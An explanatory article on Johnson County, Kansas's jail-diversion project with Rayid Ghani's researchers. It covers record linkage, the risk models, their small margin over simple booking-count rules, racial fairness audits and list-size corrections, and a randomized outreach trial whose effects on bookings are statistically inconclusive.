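# Rayid Ghani's jail diversion and mental health outreach work with Johnson County, Kansas

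## The county's records and the models built from them

Since 2016 Johnson County, Kansas, has worked with the computer scientist Rayid Ghani and his research group to predict which people with a history of mental health needs are likely to return to jail, so that county clinicians can offer them help first. A statistical model gives each person a risk score, which is used to rank people by how likely they are to be booked into the county jail again within a year. Clinicians from the Johnson County Mental Health Center, the county's public provider of mental health care, then phone or visit people near the top of the ranking. The claims that the model predicts well, that it selects people fairly by race, and that outreach keeps people out of jail each need separate evidence.

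### Help that comes after the crisis

*Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions* (Salomon, Bauman and colleagues, 2017) cites national figures showing that 64 percent of people in local jails have a mental illness and 68 percent have a substance abuse disorder. Some of these people move for years between the jail, the ambulance service, emergency rooms and shelters, and the staff of each agency see only their own part of the history. A therapist may never learn that a patient has gone to jail. In *Connecting the Dots for Better Outcomes*, Bauman recounts that paramedics in Johnson County remembered taking the same person to the emergency room for a drug overdose on Valentine's Day two years in a row, though nothing in their job allowed them to prevent a third overdose.

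In June 2016 the White House launched the Data-Driven Justice Initiative, a program for local governments that wanted to move people with mental illness out of the criminal justice system. Governments that joined promised to find people at high risk by combining data across agencies, to train first responders in calming crises, and to use risk assessment tools in deciding whom to release before trial. Davis, Austin and Patil reported in *Growing Number of Communities are Using Data to Improve Policing* that 120 jurisdictions had signed up within months. Johnson County took part. Its research partner was Data Science for Social Good, a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, where Ghani then worked. Four fellows (Matthew Bauman, Kate Boxer, Tzu-Yun Lin and Erika Salomon) built the first model that summer and in the following months. Ghani and several colleagues later moved to Carnegie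 Mellon University and continued the work there.

Johnson County, a suburban area outside Kansas City, is the most populous county in Kansas, with about 575,000 residents in 2016. It already had several ways of connecting its agencies. A single justice database has tracked people from booking through the courts since the early 1990s. In 2008 the county added My Resource Connection, a web application that lets probation officers and social service staff see who else is serving a client. According to Robert Sullivan, the county's criminal justice coordinator during the project, the county built it after an audit found that one resident was involved with 27 agencies and had 17 case managers.

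The county also had "co-responders", mental health professionals who work alongside police officers. The city of Olathe started with one in 2010. The National Association of Counties (NACo) reports that the share of cases ending in hospitalization there fell from 53.7 to 16.8 percent, while referrals to services rose from 1.2 to 38.9 percent. These figures come from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Since 2016, jail staff have used the Brief Jail Mental Health Screen, eight questions asked at booking to check for signs of serious mental illness.

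All of these routes to care start from an event such as a police call, an ambulance run or a booking, so *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) calls them reactive. My Resource Connection helps a caseworker who already has a client, but it does not identify which of several thousand former clients to call in a given month.

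### Joining the records

The county gave the fellows records from three systems. Salomon and colleagues describe their extent and their gaps.

| Source | Records | People since 2010 | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail and courts | 100,646 bookings | 50,841 | Police contacts that did not lead to a booking |
| Ambulance service | 200,479 entries | 114,574 | Emergency calls that needed no ambulance |
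| Mental health center | Over 1 million services | 19,751 | Private clinics and therapists |

The last gap matters most for a project about mental health. A resident who had seen a private psychiatrist for ten years but had never used the public center would have no mental health history in the data for this first model.

Because of health privacy law, county staff stripped direct identifiers from every record before handing it over. According to Sullivan, only four employees had access to the shared database. Names and Social Security numbers went through a hash function, which turns text into a code. The same text always produces the same code, so two records for one person can still match, but a researcher cannot read the name from the code.

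The fellows then had to decide which rows belonged to the same person. They used dedupe, an open-source program that compares pairs of rows field by field and estimates the probability of a match. It checked hashed names, hashed numbers and the census tract of the address for exact agreement, allowed small differences in dates of birth, and treated race and gender as categories. The researchers trained it to weigh these fields on just over 100 examples, which they had labelled conservatively. The jail takes fingerprints at every entry, so someone who has given two names still has one identity in its files. In a final pass, the team used those identities to merge records of the same person that dedupe had left as two people.

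The matching identified about 127,000 individuals, of whom 12,280 appeared in two or more systems. The three "people" figures in the table add up to about 185,000. The overlap between systems is too small to explain the difference, so the matching presumably also removed many duplicates within single systems, especially in the ambulance data, where paramedics had not always linked repeat patients.

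Hashing hides the similarity between names. "Catherine" and "Katherine" differ by one letter, but their hashes have nothing in common, so a program given only hashes cannot distinguish a typing error from a different person. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious procedure made such matches hard to find. A missed match splits one person's history in two, and if the jail and clinic records are not linked, that person drops out of the target group altogether. The figure of 12,280 is therefore probably too low.

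### Predicting a return to jail

The first model covered people who had dealt with both the jail and the mental health center. Bauman counts about 4,100 of them in the test year, while Sullivan gives 4,400. The model predicted whether each person would enter jail in the next 12 months. The county had the staff to reach 200 people a year, so the team judged every candidate model on the 200 people it ranked highest.

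The inputs were 252 features, each a single number or category that summarizes part of someone's record. Some were demographic (age, gender, race). Others counted contacts, such as bookings in the last week, month or year, or measured the average gap between contacts with any of the three services. A third set described the circumstances of those contacts, including the type and amount of bond, the charges, the paramedic's first impression, and the person's age when they first appeared in any public system.

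The team tested the candidate models with temporal validation, which means training a model on one period and testing it on a later one. They first trained models on what the county knew at the start of 2010 and on the bookings of 2010, then used them to predict 2011. They moved forward one year at a time, ending with models trained on 2014 that predicted 2015. This matches the position of a county official, who knows the past and must act on the coming year. A random split of the data would let a model learn from events later than those it has to predict, which would make its results look too good. The team chose its final model based on the predictions for 2011 to 2014 and set 2015 aside until it had chosen.

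The best-performing model was a random forest. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions ("any booking in the last year?") until it reaches a group with a known rate of return to jail. A random forest builds many trees, each from a random part of the data, and averages their results. This one had 100 trees, each up to 20 questions deep.

Two measures describe how good a list is. *Precision in the top k* is the share of the k highest-scored people who do go to jail within the year. *Recall* is the share of all the people who go to jail whom the list included. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 will return to jail, and that a list of 50 names contains 30 of them. Precision is 30/50, or 60 percent, and recall is 30/100, or 30 percent. In general,

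recall = precision × k ÷ (number of people who go to jail).

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) point out in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* that, when k and the population are fixed, improving a model's precision improves its recall in proportion. The two may not move in proportion within separate groups of the population, which is why recall comes up again in the question of racial fairness.

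In 2015, 102 of the 200 people the model ranked highest went to jail, a precision of 51 percent. About one in ten people in the whole target group, or roughly 410, went to jail that year, so the list's recall was about a quarter. Even a perfect model would have missed about half of those 410 people, because the list had only 200 places.

The 102 people had a total of 183 bookings and spent 6,762 days in jail, about 66 days each. Bauman writes of a chance to divert up to 18 years' worth of jail time. The county would reach that maximum only if outreach prevented all of those bookings, and a test on past records cannot show whether outreach would prevent any.

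### What a simple rule could do

Salomon and colleagues argue that a government should test simple rules before it pays for a machine learning system, which costs more to build and maintain. They used two very small decision trees as a stand-in for an experienced caseworker. The first considered only whether a person had been in jail during the past year. Of 200 people chosen from that group, 40 percent returned to jail in 2015. The second tree also considered whether the average gap between a person's contacts with any public service was above or below 611 days. According to Bauman, shorter gaps meant higher risk. For this tree, the figure was 42 percent.

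The forest therefore found 102 people, while the two rules found about 80 and 84. Its advantage was larger when measured in jail time. The people it correctly flagged spent 37 percent more days in jail than those on the two-rule list and 47 percent more than those on the one-rule list. Its results also varied less from year to year than those of the small trees.

Other accounts of this test give slightly different numbers. Sullivan reports 104 people and 6,987 days, and NACo's *Early Intervention System* (2017), an entry for an award that the county won, gives the matching 52 percent. Both may come from another run of the model. A more important difference concerns the baseline. By the 2017 manuscript's figures, the forest did 21 percent better than the two-rule tree and 28 percent better than the one-rule tree. The abstract of the conference version, *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized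 Interventions* (2018), on which Bauman is first author, reports the same 51 percent precision but describes it as 1.5 times that of a heuristic baseline and 4.6 times that of random choice. The abstract does not identify the heuristic, but a factor of 1.5 implies a baseline of about 34 percent, worse than either tree's result in 2015. The smaller margins are safer to rely on because the manuscript states the rules behind them.

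### The revised model of 2019

Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing Recidivism and Improving Outcomes for People with Complex Health Needs* describes how a later team of fellows gained access to police and public health records. The model that the county took into its field trial drew on five sources instead of three. The new police data came from the county's two largest cities and added some of the missing contacts that had not led to a booking. County staff now matched the records themselves each month, using real names and birth dates inside the county's own systems, and removed the identifiers afterwards. This avoided the spelling problem. By January 2021 the joined data held 9.5 million events for almost 1.5 million people, well over twice the county's population, because it included everyone who had ever ridden in a county ambulance or passed through the county jail, whether or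 not they lived in the county.

Rodolfa and colleagues also changed the group of people they considered and the outcome they predicted. They started with everyone who had left the jail in the past three years and was not currently back in it, about 27,000 people at any given time. For outreach, they narrowed this to about 8,000 county residents with some sign of mental health needs: contact with the mental health center, a flag from the jail screen or another jail questionnaire, or an ambulance crew's note about substance use or a behavioral or psychiatric problem. They counted only bookings that followed a new arrest, an arrest warrant or a bench warrant, which a judge usually issues when someone misses a court date. They no longer counted bookings to serve a sentence after conviction, because outreach comes too late to prevent those.

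The list was now monthly and had 100 names, the number of people the mental health center's Mobile Crisis Response Team could take on. The researchers tested candidate models as of every month from January 2013 to May 2018, and random forests again did best. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) reports 3,465 features in its version of the county's data, compared with 252 in the first model.

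In the last validation year, 82 of the 100 people with the highest risk scores returned to jail. Much of the increase from 51 percent comes from the new set-up. A list of 100 can be limited to people at higher risk than a list of 200, and people who left jail recently return more often than people who had contact with the jail at some point since 2010. The 82 percent is 4.8 times the rate in the population, which implies that about 17 percent of everyone scored returned, compared with about 10 percent in the earlier group. The published descriptions differ on who was scored. Rodolfa and colleagues developed and selected the model on the wider group of recently released people, while Lamba and colleagues report the same multiple of 4.8 for residents with mental health needs.

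The rates fall quickly further down the ranking. Forty-six percent of people with scores in the top twentieth returned to jail, compared with 2 percent of those in the bottom twentieth.

### Nine people in a hundred

The model's 82 correct names on a list of 100 is only 12 percent better than ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year, which works out at about 73 correct names. The model used thousands of features and several linked databases to identify about nine more people.

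Part of the explanation is that the simple rule used for comparison had improved. The one-rule tree of 2016 only separated people with a booking in the past year from people without one, while a count also distinguishes a person with one booking from a person with six. *Mental Health and Incarceration*, a student project by Biswas, Hou and colleagues on the county's data, also shows how much the choice of rule matters. Ranking people by their number of bookings, apparently over all years, got between 42 and 57 percent of the top 100 right, depending on the year, against 58 to 86 percent for the project's best logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a forest. The project covered a somewhat different group of people, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but recent bookings seem to provide most of the predictive information. Consistent with this, Rodolfa and colleagues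 found that more than 80 percent of their top 100 had left jail within the previous 60 days, compared with fewer than 10 percent of everyone else.

Such small margins are common when researchers try to predict what will happen to individuals. A model of homelessness risk in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) beat the best simple rule, whether someone had been homeless before, by about 20 percent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) collects several cases in which a few well-chosen variables predicted almost as well as a complex model. It also cites a theoretical result by Perdomo that where resources are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than targeting the existing ones better. Johnson County's numbers allow a rough version of that comparison. If the booking count stayed about 73 percent accurate slightly further down its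 ranking, it would take a list of 112 names, or a dozen extra outreach attempts a month, to include as many future bookings as the forest's list of 100.

Still, once the county has joined its data and automated the monthly update, the forest's better ranking takes little more work to run than a worse one. If the advantage in jail days from 2015 carried over, the nine extra people would also be among those likely to spend the most time in jail. But Rodolfa and colleagues do not report that comparison for the new model, and a gap of nine names on a single list could be partly due to chance. A county without Johnson County's data staff could reasonably start with the booking count.

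The joined records are harder to do without. A booking count needs only the jail's database, but it finds people who are often in jail, whatever the reason. In the students' models, no mental health feature ranked among the 15 most important, and Biswas and colleagues warn that some people with high scores may be heading back to jail for reasons that treatment would not address. The clinic files, the jail screen and the ambulance notes narrow 27,000 people down to the 8,000 whom a mental health team has some reason to call. The county would need these records for that even if it ranked the 8,000 by counting bookings.

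## Whether the model selected people fairly by race

A model can predict well overall and still miss more of the people in one racial group than in another. The first model's results were an early sign of this. Salomon and colleagues report that 79 percent of the 200 people it ranked highest were white, compared with 55 percent of everyone else in the target group. Black people made up about 16 percent of both. White and Black people together made up about 95 percent of the list but 71 percent of the rest, so the people underrepresented on the list were mostly those whose records gave another race or ethnicity, or none.

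These shares are not enough to show whether the list was unfair. If white people in the target group returned to jail more often, an accurate list would contain more of them. An equal share of Black people could also be too low if Black people returned more often than average. Checking for unfairness requires counting how many of the people in each group who returned to jail were on the list. Salomon and colleagues left that audit to future work.

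### Why the team measured recall

Ghani's group worked out its approach to fairness in a project in Los Angeles. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe a model for the City Attorney's Office, which wanted to prepare social service plans in advance for 150 people likely to come back into the criminal justice system. When a court uses a risk score to deny bail, false positives harm the people wrongly marked as high-risk, so researchers usually compare false positives across groups. In Los Angeles, a false positive wasted some of the staff's preparation, but a false negative harmed the person, who came back and had no plan waiting.

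Most statistics that describe false negatives are of little use when the list is very short. The false omission rate is the share of people left off the list who do return. In Los Angeles, 18,374 of 415,614 people returned within six months, or 4.42 percent. Of those who returned, 109 were on the list, so the rate among everyone else was 4.40 percent. Comparing this rate between groups would only show how often each group returns. The false negative rate, the share of returning people who were left off the list, is always close to 100 percent for such a short list. Recall, the share of returning people who were on the list, makes differences between groups easier to see. In Los Angeles it was 0.81 percent for the best-served group, 23 percent higher than the 0.66 percent for white people, but the corresponding false negative rates of 99.19 and 99.34 percent look the same.

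The team therefore chose recall disparity, which is one group's recall divided by another's. A value of 1 means the groups have equal recall, which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues call "equality of opportunity". Among the people who will return, members of each group then have the same chance of a place.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon turned this kind of reasoning into a flowchart called the Fairness Tree. Cheng explains in *What is the Fairness Tree?* that a user starts at the top and answers a policy question at each branch to arrive at a measure. A user who cannot decide on an answer follows both branches and compares the resulting measures. Lamba and colleagues explain that the tree leads to recall disparity for Johnson County because the program offers help, which makes false negatives matter more than false positives, and because it can reach only a small part of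 the people who need it.

This choice assumes that a place on the list benefits the person, and benefits people in each group about equally. Measures based on outcomes don't require the second assumption, but they can conflict. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) compares two such measures, how much each group gains from an allocation and how far each falls short of its best possible result. Groups that respond differently to services cannot be equal on both, and which group appears worse served can depend on the measure.

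### The gap in the revised model

Rodolfa and colleagues audited the model in a study of fairness and accuracy published in final form in 2021. They tested lists of 500 people, which they took as the program's four-month capacity, in ten successive periods. Among people who returned to jail within the year, white people were 50 percent more likely to be on the list than non-white people. The gap between white and Black people ranged from 40 to 100 percent across periods. In one period, the researchers also checked every candidate model, and all had a significant gap before any correction.

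The gap may depend on who is in the target group. In their student project, Biswas and colleagues found similar recall for Black and white people on lists of 100. They scored everyone released from the jail in the past two years, including people with no history of mental health needs. Their best models produced more false positives for women than for men. The class project is weaker evidence than the ten-period study, but it is a reason to repeat the audit whenever the county changes the target group.

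The length of the list also affects how a gap looks. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) give the example of one group with a 40 percent chance of help and another with a 1 percent chance. If both chances rise by one percentage point, the difference stays at 39 points, but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. They argue that officials may find a small difference in points acceptable, while the people waiting for help experience the ratio. A recall disparity of 1.5 could mean recall of 15 percent for one group and 10 percent for the other. That is a large relative advantage, but the list would still leave out most of the people who return in both groups.

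### Moving places between groups

The correction leaves the risk scores alone and changes how many places each group gets. It has four steps:

1. Take a past period for which the bookings are already known, and rank the people in each racial group separately by risk score.
2. Go down each ranking and work out, at every name, the group's recall up to that point.
3. Lengthen the group lists together so that their recall stays as equal as possible, and stop when the total reaches the number of places.
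4. Count the names from each group. In the next period, take that many people from the top of each group's new ranking.

Recall never falls as a list gets longer, so a given total has only one balanced solution, apart from tied scores. The researchers reuse the list sizes rather than the score cut-offs because scores drift over time, and a fixed cut-off could produce more names than the clinicians can handle. It takes a year to learn who returned, so the list sizes always come from data at least a year old. If the groups' rates of return change in the meantime, the correction will be somewhat off.

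Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 white people and 200 non-white people will return to jail. A list of 100 names has 75 white people, 60 of whom return, and 25 non-white people, 20 of whom return. Recall is 60/400, or 15 percent, for white people and 20/200, or 10 percent, for non-white people. The list includes 80 of the 600 people who return, so for equal recall at the same precision, it must include about 13.3 percent of those who return in each group, or about 53 white and 27 non-white people. If four in five of the people near the cut-off return, whatever their race, the county can equalize recall by moving nine places from white to non-white people. The new list has 66 white and 34 non-white people and still includes 80 who return, so its precision is unchanged.

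Precision falls if the people added to the list return less often than the people removed from it:

change in precision = places moved × (share of added people who return − share of removed people who return) ÷ length of the list.

If only half of the next non-white people in the ranking return, compared with four in five of the white people they replace, the county has to move about 11 places to equalize recall, and precision drops from 80 to about 77 percent.

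Johnson County's results were close to the first case. For the period from April 2018 to April 2019, the correction lowered precision by an average of 0.0006 across all the candidate models, or less than one person on a list of 500. The change varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 0.0087, or about four people. Over the ten periods, correcting the chosen models changed their average precision by no more than one percentage point.

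The correction brought the ratio between white and Black people's recall close to 1. It also helped for Hispanic people, but the results varied much more from period to period. Hispanic people made up only about 11 percent of the population scored, so a few bookings more or less can noticeably change their recall. A more complex method, which picked the best model separately for each group, made this worse. The researchers suspect that it chose models that had done well on a small group partly by luck. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20 percent, the complex method performed as well as the simple one.

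Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the correction reduced precision so little because places are scarce. When the list is short, many people just above and just below the cut-off will return to jail, so swapping some for others makes little difference. They expect a larger loss in programs with room for many more people, or where the data predict much less well for one group. In Los Angeles the same correction reduced precision from 72.7 to 70.7 percent, a difference of about three people on the list of 150. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) later found that, in allocating housing to homeless people, policies with racial fairness constraints had almost the same expected outcomes as the policy without them.

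If outreach works equally well for everyone, equal recall reduces bookings by the same percentage in every group, so the relative differences between groups remain. The Los Angeles team therefore also offered a version that set each group's recall in proportion to its rate of return. Recall in this version was 1.04 percent for Black people, 0.80 percent for Hispanic people and 0.66 percent for white people. If the office kept the original 150 people, this version required 228 places, compared with 218 for equal recall. The choice between the two versions depends on the purpose of the program, not on the model's accuracy.

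### Leaving race out of the data

Policymakers often propose the simpler remedy of removing race from the data. Lamba and colleagues tested this along with several other methods. In Johnson County, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average. Other features can carry much of the same information, and a model with access to race may learn that the signs of risk differ between groups.

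| Method | Result in Johnson County |
|---|---|
| Remove race from the data | Slightly less fair on average |
| Rebalance the training data by race or outcome | None of six versions gave a fair list |
| Add a fairness constraint during training | Slight improvement |
| Choose a fairer model from the candidates | Average disparity of 1.27, even after a large loss of precision |
| Set list sizes by group | Close to parity, with no appreciable loss of precision |

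The constraint failed because it balances errors around a predicted booking probability of 50%, while the county selects a fixed number of people from much higher in the ranking, where the constraint does not ensure balance. The poor result from choosing a fairer model also limits the 2021 finding. In Johnson County, the team lost almost no accuracy when it made selection fairer by moving places between groups, but it lost a lot when it looked for a single ranking that happened to be fair.

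### What the bookings leave out

All of these results use jail bookings to judge whether a prediction was correct, but bookings depend on police decisions as well as on what people do. If officers patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, they will arrest more people there for the same conduct. Lamba and colleagues warn that a fairness measure based on such records cannot reveal the bias in them.

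The problem is less serious for an offer of help than for a bail decision. The Los Angeles team argued that future contact with the justice system was the right outcome to predict, because the office would use a plan only if the person came back. Part of that argument applies to Johnson County. The county wants to prevent bookings, including those that result from heavy policing. If people in heavily policed areas get extra places, they receive more offers of help.

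But the county also wants to reach people with unmet mental health needs, and bookings do not measure those. Recall does not count people in serious difficulty whom the police never arrest. The target group also includes only people with some record of mental health problems. In their 2025 report on the field trial, Rodolfa and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic people have less access to mental health care, which could make such a record less likely. The jail screen fills some of this gap, though Biswas and colleagues point out that people may hide symptoms because they fear the consequences. A list could therefore have equal recall across races within the target group even if that group leaves out more Black and Hispanic people who need care.

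The trial report also describes a problem further down the ranking. Near the top, the model separates people who will return from people who will not about equally well for each group. In the middle and lower scores, it does this less well for Black people than for white and Hispanic people. Choosing how many people to list from each group can equalize recall there too, but it does not improve the order of names within a group, so more of the calls to Black people would go to people who were not going to return. This matters if the county extends outreach to people at moderate risk. In the report, the researchers still say they will implement the correction for regular use.

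Even a fair list may not benefit all groups equally. Clinicians may find it harder to reach some groups, and a service offered only in English will do less for people who don't speak it well. The published trial results do not break the effects down by race.

### Race-specific lists and the law

Setting list sizes by race means a white person may lose a place to a non-white person with a lower risk score. American discrimination law distinguishes between treating groups differently and producing unequal results for them. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018) applies this distinction to machine learning, calling the first "treatment disparity" and the second "impact disparity". Setting list sizes by race removes an impact disparity by introducing a treatment disparity.

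The Los Angeles team summarizes the legal debate as of 2020. Much of it concerns *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few minority candidates had scored high enough. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested that the ruling might forbid adjusting an algorithm's results by race afterwards. Others replied that the city erred by taking back a benefit people had already earned, and that the ruling does not prevent an agency from changing how it makes future decisions. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Those cases were about universities, but they make it riskier for any public agency to allocate places by race.

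Rodolfa and colleagues also answer the objection in principle. They argue that choosing a fairer but less accurate model involves the same tradeoff, only less visibly, because it also denies places to people whom the more accurate model would have selected. This is a good argument about ethics, but a court may still care whether the agency used race explicitly.

*Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) shows that a policy using personal characteristics other than race can produce smaller differences in outcomes than one using risk scores alone, but that equal outcomes may be impossible unless the policy uses group membership, such as race. The county could keep everyone on the original list and add people from the groups with lower recall. In the invented example, this would add about a dozen names. The county would still be choosing the extra people by race, though, and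 the crisis team would need time for the extra calls.

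## The field trial of outreach in 2019 and 2020

In May 2019, the county and Ghani's group began a randomized trial to test whether outreach calls helped the people on the list. Rodolfa and colleagues also wanted to know whether the risk scores would remain accurate on new data, and at what level of risk outreach would help most. They suspected that people at the very top of the ranking might need more than a crisis team could offer in a call or visit, and that people at moderate risk would benefit more.

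### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned the roughly 8,000 residents with signs of mental health needs to an outreach group or a control group. Assignments were permanent, and newcomers received theirs when they first appeared in the data. Each month the model rescored everyone, and the researchers drew 100 names for outreach from three tiers.

| Tier | Part of the ranking | Names per month | How the researchers chose them |
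|---|---|---|---|
| High | Top fifth | 40 | At random from the group's 50 highest scores |
| Medium | Middle fifth | 40 | At random from the whole tier |
| Low | Bottom two fifths | 20 | At random from the whole tier |

They drew a control list of the same size in the same way. The crisis team received its 100 names without knowing anyone's tier or rank. The high tier was narrower than the table suggests, because it took the 50 highest scorers from about 800 people in that group's top fifth. Residents in the second-highest fifth belonged to no tier.

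Nobody could appear on more than two monthly lists within a year. The researchers also skipped anyone the crisis team had contacted in the previous two months. This rule applied to both groups but may have affected them differently. A call from the trial would keep a person in the outreach group off the next lists, while a similar person in the control group could reappear the following month. This might be why lists of equal length included 276 different people in the high tier's outreach group and only 232 in its control group. If so, the outreach names came from slightly further down the ranking, which would make outreach look a little better than it was. Rodolfa and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in past bookings or days in jail, and they adjusted for both, but not for the risk score.

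Clinicians phoned people first and then knocked on their doors. They also left voicemails and door hangers, and it was often unclear whether people had received these messages. The researchers therefore estimated the intent-to-treat effect by comparing everyone selected for outreach, whether or not a clinician had reached them, with everyone on the control lists over the following year. This estimate suits the county's decision because failed attempts also take staff time.

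Rodolfa and colleagues argue that the trial withheld no care. People in the control group could still get help through every existing route, including follow-up after the jail screen. The crisis team used all its capacity for extra outreach, so randomization affected who received calls but not how many people did. It was also unclear who would benefit most. Someone who thinks the people at highest risk should come first, regardless of benefit, could still object that 60 of the 100 monthly places went to lower-risk tiers.

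### The predictions on new data

In the control group, which did not receive the extra outreach, 51 percent of people in the high tier returned to jail within a year, a much higher rate than in the other two tiers. The risk score therefore predicted returns to jail for people and months that the researchers had not used to build it.

The figure is well below the 82 percent for the top 100 in the last validation year. One likely reason is that each person could appear on only two lists, so the researchers had to replace the highest-scoring people with others further down the ranking. The pandemic also reduced bookings during part of everyone's follow-up year. Rodolfa and colleagues compare the 51 percent with the 46 percent they had found earlier for the top twentieth of the ranking. They did not also test a list based on the number of recent bookings, so the trial does not show whether the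 model was still better than that simple rule.

### Results for the people at highest risk

The table gives the results for the high tier. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the trial. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if outreach had no effect. Each 95 percent confidence interval is the estimated effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

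| Outcome within a year | Control group | Effect of outreach | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a mental health center service | 16% | +10.8 points | 3.5 | +3.9 to +17.7 | 0.002 |
| Entered a mental health center program | 10% | +4.5 points | 2.8 | −1.0 to +10.0 | 0.10 |
| Had an ambulance run | 17% | −2.9 points | 3.2 | −9.2 to +3.4 | 0.37 |
| Arrested | 24% | −6.0 points | 3.7 | −13.3 to +1.3 | 0.10 |
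| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 4.5 | −12.5 to +5.1 | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 6.8 | −25.1 to +1.5 | 0.08 |

Only the rise in the use of services is well established. It would pass a strict correction for testing six outcomes in three tiers, which requires a p-value below about 0.003. The researchers left outreach contacts and paperwork out of this measure, so the calls do not account for the rise. The true effect may be larger, because the crisis team sometimes refers people to other providers, whose records the county does not have. But the trial did not directly measure mental health, so the rise does not show that people got better.

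The intervals for all the other outcomes include zero. Rodolfa and colleagues stress that the criminal justice results are all in the same direction. This is weaker support than it sounds because the outcomes overlap. Someone who avoids an arrest often also avoids a booking and days in jail.

The trial was also too small to detect a realistic effect on bookings. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which for bookings is 12.6 points, a drop from 51 to about 38 percent. Outreach brought about 11 more people in every 100 into the center's services. If these people had the average risk for their tier, and the services prevented all their bookings, the booking rate would fall by only about 5.5 points. Detecting a true effect of 3.7 points would take a high tier of about 5,900 people instead of 508. The result for bookings is therefore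 poor evidence either way about whether outreach works.

The other two justice measures have gaps. The arrest data came only from Olathe and Overland Park, where 54 percent of the county's population lives. They included cases in which officers released the person with a notice to appear in court, but not arrests on a warrant. About 57 percent of each group lived in the two cities, so leaving out the rest of the county should not favor either group, but it misses many arrests. The count of jail days covers only the county's own jail. A person who went to a state prison or another county's jail could have spent most of the year locked up and still have few days on record.

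### Whether outreach worked best at the highest risk

Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that outreach was most effective for the people at highest risk, but they report no test of whether the effects differed between tiers. Service use rose in all three tiers, and it rose most in the high tier. Ambulance runs fell by about three points in both the high and medium tiers. The effects on arrests, bookings and jail days in the lower tiers were small and went in different directions.

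A larger estimate in one tier can easily arise by chance. Even if the effect on bookings in the medium tier were known to be exactly zero, the difference between the tiers would be 3.7 points with a standard error of 4.5. Uncertainty in the medium tier's result makes the comparison weaker. The researchers also decided to focus on the high tier after seeing the results for the others, and the preprint mentions no preregistered analysis plan.

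It also matters whether the effect is measured in relative or absolute terms. If outreach prevented one booking in ten at every level of risk, the rate would fall by five percentage points in a tier where half the people return to jail, but by one point in a tier where a tenth do. Outreach would then prevent more bookings per call in the higher tier, although the relative reduction would be the same in both.

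The trial set out to compare tiers because risk and benefit are different quantities. A risk score estimates what will happen to a person without help. The benefit is the difference that help makes:

benefit = chance of a booking without outreach − chance of a booking with outreach.

Suppose outreach lowers the chance of a booking from 80 to 78 percent for one group and from 40 to 30 percent for another. A hundred calls to each group would keep two people out of jail in the first and ten in the second, even though the first group's risk is twice as high. A person at very high risk may need housing or intensive treatment that a call cannot provide.

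A large experiment with student aid shows that targeting by risk can work very badly. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders to renew financial aid applications among more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent. Reminding only the students least likely to apply did very poorly. The reminders worked best on students with a middling chance of applying. Reminding the best-chosen half of the students would have achieved about three quarters of the gain from reminding everyone.

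The connection between risk and benefit is looser in other programs. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined five randomized trials in areas such as job training, schooling and pain treatment. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. Choosing people by predicted benefit did much better than choosing by risk when the researchers simulated very accurate predictions. With the data the trials had actually collected, it was clearly better in only one of the five.

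Johnson County would face the same difficulty, because it had no earlier trial to learn from when it built its model, and 508 people are far too few to train one that predicts who responds to outreach. Rodolfa and colleagues say that a larger trial could randomize people across the whole range of risk and use the results to train such a model. Clinicians' judgment might also help, though the Johnson County crisis team had no say in who was on its list. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023), which reports a randomized trial of a Chicago program, found that the declines were concentrated among people whom outreach workers had referred and who also had higher predicted risk.

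*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that a county may also have moral reasons to help the people at highest risk first, even if others would benefit more. Sharma and Wilder found that, where choosing by benefit worked at all, a policymaker usually had to value gains to a fairly high-risk person at least 4.5 times as much as gains to a fairly low-risk person for choosing by risk to be the better option.

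### The pandemic and the unfinished preprint

The Johnson County jail recorded about 1,100 bookings a month before the pandemic and, on average, about 40 percent fewer during it. If officers mainly stopped booking people for minor offenses, the bookings that outreach could most easily prevent had already disappeared.

Everyone's follow-up year overlapped with the pandemic, so Rodolfa and colleagues split the high tier by date of entry. People who entered before October 2019 had at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic. For them, outreach lowered bookings by an estimated 5.4 points, compared with 1.7 points for people who entered later. Judging by the reported p-values, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so it provides little evidence about whether the pandemic weakened outreach. The effect on service use was similar for both groups,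 at 9.8 and 11.3 points.

Apart from the rise in service use, only one result in this part of the analysis was statistically significant. Ambulance runs fell by 4.9 points in the high and medium tiers combined during the earlier period (p = 0.03). The researchers combined these tiers after noticing that their estimates were similar, which makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance.

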